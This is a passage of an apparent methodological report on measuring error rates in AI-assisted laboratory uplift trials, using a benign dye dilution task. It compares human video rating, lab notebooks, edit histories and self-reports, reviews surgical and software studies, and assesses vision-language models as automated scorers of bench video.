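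Raters can be useful without being experts in the task itself. In the study of independence-scaled assessment, six operating-room nurses agreed more closely on OSATS totals than ten surgeons and senior trainees did (0.91 against 0.78). However, the nurses were not laypeople, as each had assisted in at least 50 of these operations. The study also used only three films, chosen to show three levels of experience, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because people with similar training can make the same mistake. Before relying on less experienced raters, organisers should compare those raters' codes with technicians' codes for the same clips.

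When two raters disagree, someone has to decide which code enters the data. In the study of school music groups, the researchers went back to the coding manual and reached a consensus. Discussion can favour the more senior rater, so a third person could instead review each disputed moment without knowing who marked it. With either method, reliability has to be calculated from the codes as they stood before disagreements were resolved, because resolving them makes agreement complete.

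Two raters' lists also help to estimate how many errors both missed. In the 100-step example, rater B marked 10 of the 15 errors that rater A found. If B caught two-thirds of all errors, there were about 22 or 23. The raters together marked 20, so they both missed two or three. This estimate assumes that every mark is correct and that the raters miss errors independently. But an error behind the participant's hand is hard for anyone to see, so the number missed is probably higher.

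In the same example, a film with two raters could yield up to 20 errors after adjudication, while the same film with one rater would yield 15. If more of the AI arm's films had two raters, that arm would appear to make more mistakes. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* avoided mixing the two kinds of data. Two coders each scored two-thirds of the trials, so both scored one-third. For these shared trials, the study used one coder's scores, picked at random for each animal, and used the overlap only to measure reliability. A third coder, who didn't know the study's questions, scored another 15% sample.

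### Choosing which film to score

Scoring all the video from a large trial is not feasible. At 22 hours of rating per hour of video, roughly the pace of Sirajudeen and colleagues, scoring the approximately 22,600 hours of Hong and colleagues' trial once would take about 497,000 hours, or 276 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Coarser coding, at 1.6 hours per hour of video, would still take that person 20 years, and just watching the video would take more than 12.

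Boal and colleagues suggest coding short clips of the key phases of an operation, with several raters for each clip. A trial can do something similar, but its choice of clips can bias the comparison. For instance, scoring each person's last dye row would compare people who stopped because they had passed with people who were still failing. Scoring the eighth attempt would leave out everyone who had needed fewer attempts, as people in the AI arm typically did.

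A fairer plan is to have every participant make one dye row in the first week and another near the end, whether or not they have already passed. With 153 participants and ten minutes a row, this produces 51 hours of film, which take about 1,120 hours to rate in detail. Averaging each participant's two scores reduces some of the effect of luck, and the change between them shows how much the participant learned.

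The other tasks need a random sample. The box-lifting researchers drew their 84 lifts from 530 in a way that kept at least 77% of the workers in the sample. In a laboratory trial, organisers could draw six five-minute clips of bench work per participant, spread over the weeks and tasks, which would add 76.5 hours of film and about 1,680 hours of rating. Participants who spend longer reading will have less bench work to sample, so the organisers should also report the hours at the bench for each arm.

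| Part of the plan | Hours of film | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two scheduled dye rows each | 51 | 1,122 |
| Six random clips each | 76.5 | 1,683 |
| Second rater for a quarter of both | – | 701 |
| Total | 127.5 | 3,506 |

The total is about two person-years of work and covers just over half a percent of the footage. Rating 77 rows a second time would place a reliability of 0.60 between roughly 0.44 and 0.73, a range that is still wide but much narrower than nine or eleven films allow. If the pilot shows that one rater is too unreliable for the main comparison, the organisers can pay for a second rating of every scheduled row, which would add about 840 hours, and leave the random clips as they are.

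Random clips will catch too few rare errors to compare the arms. An error that each participant makes once in 20 hours of bench work would appear about four times in the whole sample. Staff can look for such errors in the video recorded before a failed assay, but the organisers should exclude any found this way from the error rates, because staff would search more video from an arm with more failed assays.

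## Video, lab notebooks and participants' own accounts compared

Coding just over half a percent of the footage leaves nearly all of a trial without a process score. Lab notebooks and self-reports cover every session and are easy to collect, so organisers will be tempted to use them for the rest. Whether that works depends on how much of what happens at the bench each one records.

### How each record arises and fails

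A camera records whatever is in view, important or not, but misses anything hidden behind a hand or too small to see. A notebook entry exists only if the participant noticed an event, thought it mattered and stopped to write it down. A self-report, such as an answer in an exit survey, also depends on memory, and the person answering may want to look competent. But only participants know what they were trying to do, so their accounts can supply reasons that video can't show.

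| Event in the dye row | Video | Notebook | Self-report at the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dial stands at 450 µL and the participant never notices | Misses it, unless a camera can read the dial | "500 µL" | "500 µL" |
| The participant reuses a tip without thinking | Shows it | Nothing | "I always changed tips" |
| The participant expels an air bubble and draws up the dye again | Shows it | Probably nothing, since no harm followed | Probably nothing |
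| The participant swaps two tubes behind a raised arm and realises later | Misses it | The swap, if the participant is candid | Perhaps the swap |
| The participant makes every tube straight from the stock | Shows the method but not the reason | The method, perhaps with the reason | The reason, perhaps improved by hindsight |

Surgical records have similar gaps. *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*, a pilot study in gynaecology, notes that errors and near misses often go undocumented, mostly because someone corrects them before the patient is harmed. The review *Automated Capture of Intraoperative Adverse Events Using Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers who work from existing records often start from a death or a repeat operation and look backwards, so they may miss these events.

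People also fail to report mistakes they know they made. In *Intraoperative adverse events among surgeons in Singapore*, a survey at four hospitals, 21.4% of respondents had not reported an adverse event to the hospital and 9.7% had reported only some. The paper cites earlier research that attributed this to fear of litigation and reprisal, and to the lack of a clear definition of what to report. The percentages are self-reported, so the true figures may be higher. Trial participants risk less than surgeons do by reporting a mistake, but some will still prefer not to write down that they put dye in the wrong tube.

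Organisers can check some self-reports against instrument data. Hong and colleagues report that for the RNA task in the Active Site trial, participants reported their own results and submitted the raw data files, which staff used to verify those results. But instrument files do not show how many times someone mixed a tube or whether they changed the tip.

### What an edit history proves

Many electronic lab notebooks store a time stamp and the earlier wording whenever someone changes an entry. This history, often called an audit trail, shows how the record changed but doesn't prove what happened at the bench. Suppose the notebook for one dye row has the following history.

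| Time | Edit history | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A full page appears at once, including "Mixed each tube five times" | Film: the stock bottle is still closed |
| 10:21 | The participant adds "All steps done as written" | Film: the participant mixed tube 1 only three times, at 10:09 |
| 10:40 | No change | Plate reader: tube 3 is too weak and the row fails |
| 10:52 | The participant adds "Air bubble in tube 3" | Film: a hand hid the pipette tip during that transfer |

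The history proves that someone using this account had saved certain words by a certain time, and it preserves any wording that they later changed. The 10:02 entry can't be an observation, because the participant had not started, so it is probably a plan or a draft from a chatbot or website. The participant wrote the 10:21 entry before the result came out, so the failure can't have influenced it. The 10:52 entry came afterwards and may be an honest memory or a guess that explains the failure.

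None of these time stamps shows that an entry is true. The 10:21 entry was written early and never altered, but it is wrong. The history also can't show who composed a pasted sentence or, if people share a login, who was typing. It records when an entry was written, which may be hours after the work was done. If the laptop was offline, the time stamp may show only when the software next reached the server. A missing entry is even weaker evidence, because it can mean that nothing went wrong, that the participant didn't notice a problem, or that they were too busy to record it.

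Organisers can make the history more informative by asking participants to complete each entry before they see the assay result, then locking the entry. Participants would put later additions in a separate field. They could also keep plans and observations on different pages, so that nobody mistakes a pasted method for a record of what someone did.

### Surgeons' notes against video

Surgeons normally write a note after each operation. *Imaging for Quality Control*, a pilot study of bowel cancer operations, compared such notes with video by counting how many key steps each covered adequately. For freeing and removing the bowel, video covered 72.7% of the steps, while notes from a group of earlier operations covered 35.6%. For control of the blood vessels, the earlier notes covered 72.7% and video covered 40.0% (8 of 20 steps). Adding the notes from the filmed operations to the video raised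 that coverage to 65% (13 of 20).

Video also has an overall advantage over notes in open surgery. In *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes*, filmed operations had an average completeness score of 83.86%, compared with 54.47% for operations with notes only. The paper also cites a study of 79 gallbladder removals in which video covered 92.3% of the steps and notes covered 78%.

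Notes might improve if people made them during the work. *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report* tested this in 79 gallbladder removals at four Dutch centres, where surgeons described the essential steps aloud as they operated. Dictation adequately covered the careful dissection around the duct and artery in 61.0% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the written notes. But the written notes did better on the cutting of the duct (100% against 77.9%) and the removal of the gallbladder from the liver (98.7% against 68.8%). Overall, the two methods did not differ significantly.

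The written notes almost always covered the milestones but usually left out how the surgeon had safely reached one of them. A dye-row notebook would probably have the same bias, recording that the plate was loaded but not the number of mixing strokes. Asking participants to talk as they work might capture more of the handling, but they would probably fall silent during the hardest moments. Talking could also change the work, since someone who has to announce each tip change is less likely to forget one.

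All these percentages measure only whether a record covers a step, and a record can cover every step but describe several incorrectly. An uplift trial needs the stricter test of comparing what participants wrote with what they did.

### Judging one's own skill

In *Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills*, Nayar, Musto and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 studies with 1,753 participants. People tended to overestimate their performance. They judged it more accurately if they were experienced or had watched a video of themselves, and less accurately under stress. Novices in an uplift trial lack experience, and many will be under stress because they keep failing.

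*Are Plastic Surgery Trainees Accurate Assessors of Their Own Microsurgical Skill?* (Carolan, Milling and colleagues, 2023) compared trainees' and experts' error counts for the same work. Each of 27 trainees stitched a chicken's artery under a microscope, then marked which of ten listed errors appeared in a magnified photograph of the result. Two experts scored the same photographs without knowing whose work they showed.

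| Group | Median errors by the trainees' own count | Median errors by the experts' count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 novices | 4.5 | 7.25 |
| 7 specialist trainees | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The novices' count was low either because they didn't recognise their errors or because they didn't want to admit them. They can't have forgotten them, because they had the photograph and the list in front of them. The two groups' medians differ by half an error in the trainees' own counts and by 2.75 in the experts' counts. The better group also reported its errors more fully, which hid most of its advantage. The same could happen in an uplift trial if AI helped people both to make fewer mistakes and to recognise the ones they made.

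Long experience doesn't help people notice errors too small to feel. In *Quantifying Soft-Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 specialist surgeons with a median of 20 years' practice. Each surgeon inserted two hearing implants into artificial models of the bone around the inner ear while sensors measured force, pressure and movement. The surgeons' ratings of how gently they had worked had effectively no correlation with the measured scores (−0.08), and they couldn't tell which of their two insertions had gone better. Someone using a pipette mistakenly set to 450 µL is just as unlikely to feel the error.

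Self-assessment did better in other studies. For *Self-assessment in laparoscopic surgical skills training*, Ganni, Chmarra and colleagues (2016) asked 35 surgical residents from the Netherlands, India and Romania to rate their own gallbladder removals. The correlation with experts' ratings was above 0.5 in every category except tissue handling, where it was 0.3. In *Medical education during the COVID-19 pandemic*, students who had learned to examine the head and neck online predicted their own level to within one point of the expert's rating in 81.9% of examinations. On a five-point scale, though, two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time.

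Two sets of ratings can also agree on average while disagreeing about individuals. In *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a study of trainee veterinary surgeons, self-ratings and expert ratings did not differ significantly overall, but the kappa between them was only 0 to 0.18. Some trainees rated themselves too high and others too low. Errors like these would partly cancel out in a trial arm's average, but only if they were the same in both arms. None of these studies compared people working with and without AI, so they can't show whether the errors would be the same.

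Confidence is an even weaker substitute for skill. *Surgical confidence and competence among US veterinary students* (Arcega Castillo, Schulte and Wilkins, 2026) found that 13 students became significantly more confident in 10 of 11 areas during a ten-day surgical campaign. Supervisors rated the students' skill only at the end, so nobody can tell whether skill rose as much as confidence. Organisers who survey confidence at the start and end of a trial should also test skill both times.

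### How much developers thought AI had helped

The best-known gap between self-report and measurement in an AI trial comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

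The "measured" times were also self-reports, because developers logged how long they had spent on each task. The study therefore compares durations recorded after each task with developers' judgments of AI's effect over months of work. The durations are much easier to report, because judging AI's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. An uplift trial should likewise ask participants how many rows they made today, and use the comparison between arms to determine whether AI helped.

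Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, 29% of the hours worked, at a resolution of about ten seconds. This let them see how developers divided their time with and without AI. Their study is a precedent for coding part of a trial's footage to help explain a result that comes from other records.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 did not find the same slowdown. METR (2026) found that AI reduced task times by an estimated 18% for ten of the original developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true reduction was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without it.

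The follow-up showed that AI can change the records as well as the work. Some developers told METR that they wrote different amounts of documentation in the two conditions. Others found it hard to report the time they spent on a task because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. But the 2025 experiment is the only study METR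 knows of that surveyed and measured the same people on the same question, so there is no reliable way to correct the newer figures.

Computer logs only partly solve the problem of relying on people's memories. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the analysis treats as a soft upper bound. Because the transcripts record only the work done with AI, the time without it is still a guess.

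Participants' opinions about AI also depend on whether they have used it. Hong and colleagues report that between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Each group had experienced only one of the two conditions it was comparing.

### Estimating the errors that no record caught

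No single record contains every error, but researchers can estimate the total from two incomplete records. Suppose coders find 40 errors in the video of some dye rows and 15 in the notebooks for the same rows, with 12 appearing in both. The notebooks contain 12 of the 40 errors found on video, or 30%.

If the notebooks also contain 30% of all the errors, filmed or not, then their 15 errors are 30% of the total, which must be 50. The general formula is

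total ≈ (errors on film × errors in notebooks) / errors in both = 40 × 15 / 12 = 50

This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the film is the first catch and the notebooks are the second.

| | In the notebooks | Not in the notebooks | Total |
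|---|---|---|---|
| **On film** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Not on film** | 3 | 7 (estimated) | 10 |
| **Total** | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The two records together contain 43 different errors, so the estimate implies that seven more appear in neither. As with two raters watching the same film, the estimate assumes that errors are left out of one record independently of the other.

That assumption is probably false. A large spill is easy to see on video and hard for the participant to ignore, while a slightly short transfer may go unnoticed both on video and by the participant. Suppose there were 100 errors, 20 conspicuous and 80 inconspicuous. The video shows all the conspicuous errors and a quarter of the inconspicuous ones, while the notebooks record 55% of the conspicuous errors and 5% of the inconspicuous ones.

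| Kind of error | Actual number | On film | In the notebooks | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Inconspicuous | 80 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 15 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 50, half the true number. The overlap is large because the same conspicuous errors appear in both records, which makes each record look more complete than it is. Applying the formula to each kind of error separately gives the correct figures, 20 and 80. But the 80 depends on a single shared error, and one more match would have halved it. In practice, coders also can't sort errors so neatly by how conspicuous they are.

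The estimate can also be too high. If the video catches mainly handling errors and the notebooks mainly wrong settings, few errors will appear in both, and the formula gives a large total when the overlap is small. The estimate also rises, to 60, if coders fail to recognise two of the 12 matches. It falls to 40 if the three errors found only in notebooks never happened. Organisers should therefore use the method as a rough check on how much their records miss, and should not compare the arms on estimated totals alone.

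### When AI changes what people report

In an uplift trial, AI could easily bias the comparison between arms by changing the share of errors that notebooks miss, because a chatbot that helps with the work can also help with the notes. If notebooks missed 70% of errors in both arms, the comparison would be noisier, but the ratio of recorded errors between the arms would stay about the same.

Suppose participants in each arm make 100 errors. Those in the internet arm write down 20 of them, and those in the AI arm write down 40. The notebooks would show twice as many errors in the AI arm, although both arms made the same number. If AI instead halved the errors to 50 and participants in that arm still recorded 40% of them, the notebooks would list 20 errors in each arm, and a comparison based on them would miss a large benefit.

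AI could raise the share of errors that participants record. A chatbot may prompt them to describe each step and then turn their answers into a full notebook entry. Participants may also learn from it that reusing a pipette tip was a mistake, which someone in the internet arm might never find out. A participant who asks the chatbot about an air bubble has also documented it without opening the notebook. If coders count errors mentioned in chats, they are searching a record that exists in only one arm.

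AI could also make the notes less accurate. A participant may ask a chatbot for a tidy entry before starting, as in the 10:02 example, and never correct it, so the notebook would describe perfect work. After a failed assay, a chatbot may suggest contamination as the likely cause, and the participant may write this down as fact. Coders would then record an error that nobody saw and that may not have happened.

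A common template would narrow the gap. Both arms could answer the same short questions after each row, such as "Did you use one tip for more than one transfer?" But these questions teach people which actions matter, and could reduce errors in later rows. Organisers could forbid participants from using AI to write notes, but a realistic user would not have that restriction, and AI could still help participants recognise mistakes.

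### Checking the notebooks with film

Organisers can measure the difference in reporting by comparing the notebooks with film of a random subsample of sessions in both arms. Participants should not know which sessions are in the subsample, because they might take more careful notes in those sessions. The simplest way to keep them from knowing is to film every session and choose the subsample at random after the notebooks are locked. If storage is too expensive, organisers can leave the cameras in place and record only randomly chosen sessions, provided participants have agreed to this in advance.

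Two teams then work separately. Blinded raters code the film without seeing the notebooks. Other staff turn each notebook into a list of claims, such as "changed the tip before tube 2", without seeing the film. A third person matches the two lists by step and sees only the short claims, because the style of the full entries might reveal the arm. This produces two figures for each arm:

- the share of filmed errors that the notebooks record
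- the share of notebook claims that the film contradicts, counting only steps that are clearly visible

Suppose the film shows 100 errors in each arm, and the notebooks record 20 of them in the internet arm and 40 in the AI arm. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 if every error is independent. The real interval would be wider, because someone who fails to write down one error probably omits others too. Still, a few dozen rows per arm could reveal a reporting gap large enough to make a notebook-based comparison misleading. The second figure matters just as much, because participants in an arm with long, fluent entries may record more of their errors and also make more false claims.

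Some disagreement between video and notebook reveals little about the participants. The clocks may differ, the matcher may have paired the wrong steps, or the error may be a borderline case on which two raters would also disagree. Organisers can estimate this background level by having a second rater code some of the same video. Disagreement above that level, on steps the camera shows clearly, can be attributed to the participants.

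The most interesting case is when the video shows an error but the notebook entry describes the step as correct. Participants who don't know they made a mistake can't repair it, or mention it when they ask a chatbot why the row failed. If participants in the AI arm record twice as many of their errors as those in the control arm, AI may have taught them to notice mistakes, which would be a gain in ability even if it didn't change the assay results.

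If participants with AI record more of their errors in their notebooks, AI may have helped them notice more errors or just made them write more. To tell which, organisers can give both arms a form with the same specific questions as soon as filming ends. Participants who noticed an error but didn't write it down can report it there. If the gap between the arms disappears on the form, AI mainly changed what people wrote. If it remains, AI probably changed what they noticed, although some participants may still conceal mistakes on the form.

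## Scoring bench video with AI models

People can code only a small part of a large trial's film, but a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text, could go through all of it. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes a system that compares film of an experiment with a written protocol and produces a lab note listing the mistakes. Each note took just over two minutes and cost less than a dollar in model fees. If a dye row cost about the same, scoring two rows from each of 153 participants would cost about $300, while detailed human rating would take more than 1,100 hours. Whether such scores can replace a human rater's depends on which errors the model misses and how often it marks correct work as a mistake.

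### From film to a time-stamped record

Scoring a video takes five stages. The model first cuts the video into segments, ideally one for each step of the protocol. In each segment, it identifies the action and the objects, such as a hand drawing liquid from tube 1. It then matches the segments to the steps of the reference protocol, which is called step alignment, and flags any deviations. Finally, it lists the deviations with timestamps so that a person can check them. Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If the model mistakes tube 2 for tube 3, it may report one skipped tube and one repeated tube when the participant did nothing wrong.

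Most earlier systems used a separate program for each stage and needed labelled video of the same task for training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) used one general-purpose model for every stage. They gave it video of people cooking and a numbered list of the recipe's steps, but no training examples. For each segment, the model returned the start and end times, the matching step, a yes-or-no error flag and a short explanation of any error. Including which steps depended on which tended to make the results worse, because one misidentified early segment led to errors in later ones. Organisers who accept steps in more than one order should therefore give the model a plain list and use ordinary software to check the order afterwards.

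For the four-error clip of the dye row, a model's record might look like this, with a technician's check in the last column.

| Time | Matched step | Model's flag | Technician's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:14–0:21 | 6. Mix tube 1 | Error: three strokes instead of five | Right |
| 0:22–0:33 | 5. Transfer from tube 1 to tube 2 | None | Missed a reused tip |
| 0:43–0:54 | 4. Fit a fresh tip | Error: tip comes loose twice | Wrong: the counting rules allow this |
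| 0:55–1:11 | 5. Transfer to tube 3 | Error: draws from tube 1, then returns the liquid | Right |
| 1:12–1:21 | 5. Transfer to tube 3 | Error: air bubble in the tip | Right |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the model flags, which is three of four (75%) here. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, also three of four here. F1 combines the two into one score, which is also 75% here.

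Real results are lower. On one set of cooking films, Ozsoy and colleagues' best version averaged an F1 of 41.0 out of 100, and the best system trained on those recipes averaged 39.0. On a longer and more varied set, their version scored 17.9. Its output for the first set also scored 84.1 on a different measure, error detection accuracy, so readers need to know which measure a reported score uses.

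### What the laboratory datasets label

For *FineBio*, 32 people performed 226 mock experiments, totaling 14.5 hours, with distilled water in place of the reagents. Annotators marked 3,541 steps, which lasted 14.3 seconds on average, and divided them into 50,659 hand operations of about 0.9 seconds each. They labeled each operation with a verb, the object in the hand and any object it affects. Drawing liquid from a tube, for example, takes five operations: taking the pipette, pressing the plunger, inserting the tip, releasing the plunger and withdrawing. The steps follow a fixed order, but people can do the operations within a step in any order they like. The dye row has the same structure, since the transfer has to come before the mixing, but a participant can open the stock bottle before or after picking up the pipette.

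A model trained on these labels identified the right step in 90.2% of frames. It was less accurate at finding the boundaries between steps, and it sometimes confused adding one liquid with adding another because the hand movements are so similar. In the dye row, the transfers from tube 2 to tube 3 and from tube 3 to tube 4 look just as similar.

A model can learn little about errors from *FineBio*, however, because the researchers refilmed anyone who made an unrecoverable mistake or did the steps in the wrong order. They later excluded four trials with critical errors and kept six with minor ones.

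*ProBio* (2023), a dataset from a molecular biology laboratory, also labels the work at several levels. In one of its tests, models must track transparent solutions, which is difficult in bench video because water in a clear tube is hard to see.

LabSuperVision does include footage of errors. Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (*LabOS*, 2025) assembled it from more than 200 sessions that seven researchers filmed as they worked. Each session comes with an expert's protocol for comparison. Five annotators marked when each step began and ended and labelled errors by type, such as a breach of sterile technique or wrong timing. In some clips, the researcher adds several reagents without changing the pipette tip or leaves out a reagent. Another 246 short clips show only pipette use, labelled as correct or as one of five kinds of mistake, including reusing a tip and touching it against a surface. These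 mistakes are similar to those that raters would look for in a dye row.

### LabSuperVision and the 90% figure

Cong and colleagues used LabSuperVision to test four models available in 2025. The models had to write out the protocol from the video or identify what had gone wrong, and five experts scored the answers from 0 to 5. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for writing out the protocol. The leading models scored only about 2 for identifying errors. The team then trained its own models on *FineBio*, LabSuperVision and footage from a video journal. The largest was more than 90% accurate at detecting errors in footage held back from training.

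That figure is hard to interpret, because the paper's main text doesn't report what share of the test video contained errors or how often the model flagged correct work. A model can score well by always giving the more common answer. In the cooking videos that Feldman and colleagues used, 89% of the 4,741 labelled segments are correct, so a model could score 89% by calling every segment correct. In that dataset's official test set, 173 of the 188 whole videos contain a mistake or a correction, so a model could score 92% by calling every video faulty.

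LabSuperVision has a more balanced mix of clips with and without errors. Of its 66 third-person clips matched to a protocol, 16 have a labelled error, so a model that always answered "no error" would be right 76% of the time. If the held-out videos had a similar share of errors, a score above 90% reflects some ability to detect them.

But many of those errors were probably staged, since correct and faulty versions of the same task were filmed within minutes of each other. Someone demonstrating a reused tip is likely to do it in plain view and do everything else properly, whereas a novice may fumble, block the camera and make three mistakes at once. Staged and natural errors therefore need separate scores. *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset of industrial work, could make this possible because it contains both planned and unplanned mistakes. Generated video is not yet a good alternative to filming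 errors. *LabInstruct* (2026), a test of eight video generators, reports that they often kept the laboratory scene intact but missed, reordered or obscured the required actions.

The film held back for testing may also have been too similar to the training film. With only seven people filming, the same person and bench could appear in both, and the main text doesn't rule this out. Such overlap would matter because an uplift trial's participants would all be new to the model. *FineBio* avoids it by keeping all of a participant's film in the same set.

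### Missing steps and invented ones

In *ExpVid*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 7,800 questions about 390 filmed experiments. For comparison, they recruited 15 undergraduates with no specialised training in biomedicine or related sciences.

| Task | GPT-5 | Best of the 20 models | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the action | 71.9 | 80.8 | 55.5 |
| Read a quantity | 59.5 | 73.2 | 61.3 |
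| Choose the right order of steps | 85.1 | 87.1 | 69.8 |
| Find the missing step | 26.8 | 27.2 | 45.6 |

The best models outscored the students on most tasks but were much worse at finding a step that the researchers had cut from the video. This could make them poor raters of novices, who often skip steps. The high scores for ordering steps also overstate how well the models interpret video. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.0 with the video and 79.6 without any images, so it could work out most of the answers from general knowledge.

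General knowledge can mislead an AI rater. Xu and colleagues examined cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without extended reasoning but incorrectly with it. When it reasoned, the model often described a sensible workflow instead of the one in the video. Novices often don't follow a sensible workflow, so a model that makes this error may report that they changed tips between tubes when they didn't.

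The test by Skowronek and colleagues is closer to what a trial would need. A scientist deliberately made 70 mistakes in 28 filmed experiments with 421 steps in total. The system, built on Gemini 2.5 models, had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.41, so it found about 52 of the mistakes and raised about 75 false alarms. It correctly passed about 79% of the 351 correct steps. Its overall accuracy was 77%. A system that flagged nothing would be less useful, because it would miss every mistake, yet it would have scored 83%, so accuracy is a poor way to compare them.

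Recall also varied greatly by type of error. The system found 91% of omitted steps, 53% of errors in how the scientist carried out a step, and 38% of changes in order. It sampled one frame a second, and Skowronek and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to fast actions. A hand operation in *FineBio* lasts 0.9 seconds on average, so a model given one frame a second could miss some mixing strokes entirely. Organisers can sample more frames, at a higher cost.

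A scoring model that detects some kinds of error better than others could distort a trial's results. Suppose participants without AI skip 60 steps and make 40 handling errors, while participants with AI skip 30 and make the same 40. The true total falls by 30%, from 100 to 70. A model that detects 91% of omissions and 53% of handling errors would count about 75.8 and 48.5, a fall of 36%, even if it raised no false alarms. This would exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance, because the model is better at detecting the kind of error that the assistance prevented. Reporting omissions and handling errors separately avoids this problem.

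### What models of late 2026 still get wrong

Companies have since replaced all of these models. *Video-Index* (2026) reports an overall score of 64.5 on *ExpVid* in a 32-frame run, but an overall score can't show whether models have improved at finding missing steps. Other recent tests cover parts of a rater's job, particularly visual perception.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and a model passes a set only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries. On vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% of the sets and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers)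 and miscounting (23%).

These questions use still images, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results don't give an error rate for bench video. The types of mistake are still informative. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as being off by one. In the dye row, counting four mixing strokes instead of five would mark a correct step as an error. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of failures, and both are common when a hand moves in front of a rack of tubes.

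More reasoning doesn't help models much on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 on vision. In 8% of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. In 2025, *ExpVid* reported a similar tendency in a model that described the expected workflow instead of the filmed one.

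Other benchmarks are harder. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), the tested models, including GPT-6 Astra, counted with accuracies from 4.6% to 27.5%. *LabWorld* (2026) compared the pipette's true outline in ten videos with the outline each system produced. The score was the area the two outlines shared divided by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.156 and a dedicated system averaged 0.501. A pipette is thin, so a small shift greatly reduces the overlap. Even so, organisers who want to measure a pipette's angle or the depth of its tip would do better with a specialised tool than with a general model.

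Models can also detect an action but misjudge it. In *LabOPBench* (2026), eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8% on questions about laboratory evidence, and misread evidence made up 40% of their errors. In one case, experts judged that someone had applied a sample in the standard way, but the model classed the technique as non-standard and attributed a poor result to it. An uplift trial would record this misjudgment as an execution error by a participant who had made none.

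### Why most flags may be wrong

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a trial's video shows 10,000 steps, and 500 of them (5%) contain an error. A model with 90% sensitivity flags 450 of those 500. Specificity is the share of correct steps that the model leaves unflagged, so with 90% specificity it also flags 950 of the 9,500 correct steps. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags, about one in three, are right.

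| Errors in 10,000 steps | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% | 495 | 950 | 34% |
| 500 | 90% | 99% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 500 | 74% | 79% | 370 | 1,995 | 16% |

Improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity, because there are 19 correct steps for every faulty one. The last row uses figures from Skowronek and colleagues' test, where precision was as high as 41% because a sixth of the steps contained a mistake. If only 5% of steps contained mistakes, about one in six of the same system's flags would be correct.

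A person can remove the false flags by checking every flagged step. In the first row, this means watching only 14% of the steps, but the person would not see the 50 errors that the model missed among the 8,600 unflagged steps. Checking a random tenth of the unflagged steps as well would find about five of these errors, enough for only a rough estimate of how many the model missed.

Unchecked flags can also hide a difference between the arms. Suppose participants without AI make 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps and participants with AI make 500. The model in the first row would raise 1,800 flags in the internet arm and 1,400 in the AI arm. AI has halved the errors, but the flags fall by only 22%. If the organisers know the model's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the counts:

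errors ≈ (flags − (1 − specificity) × steps) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (1,800 − 1,000) / 0.8 = 1,000 for the internet arm and (1,400 − 1,000) / 0.8 = 500 for the AI arm. The correction is only as accurate as the two rates, which organisers have to measure on their own video.

### Validating a model as a rater

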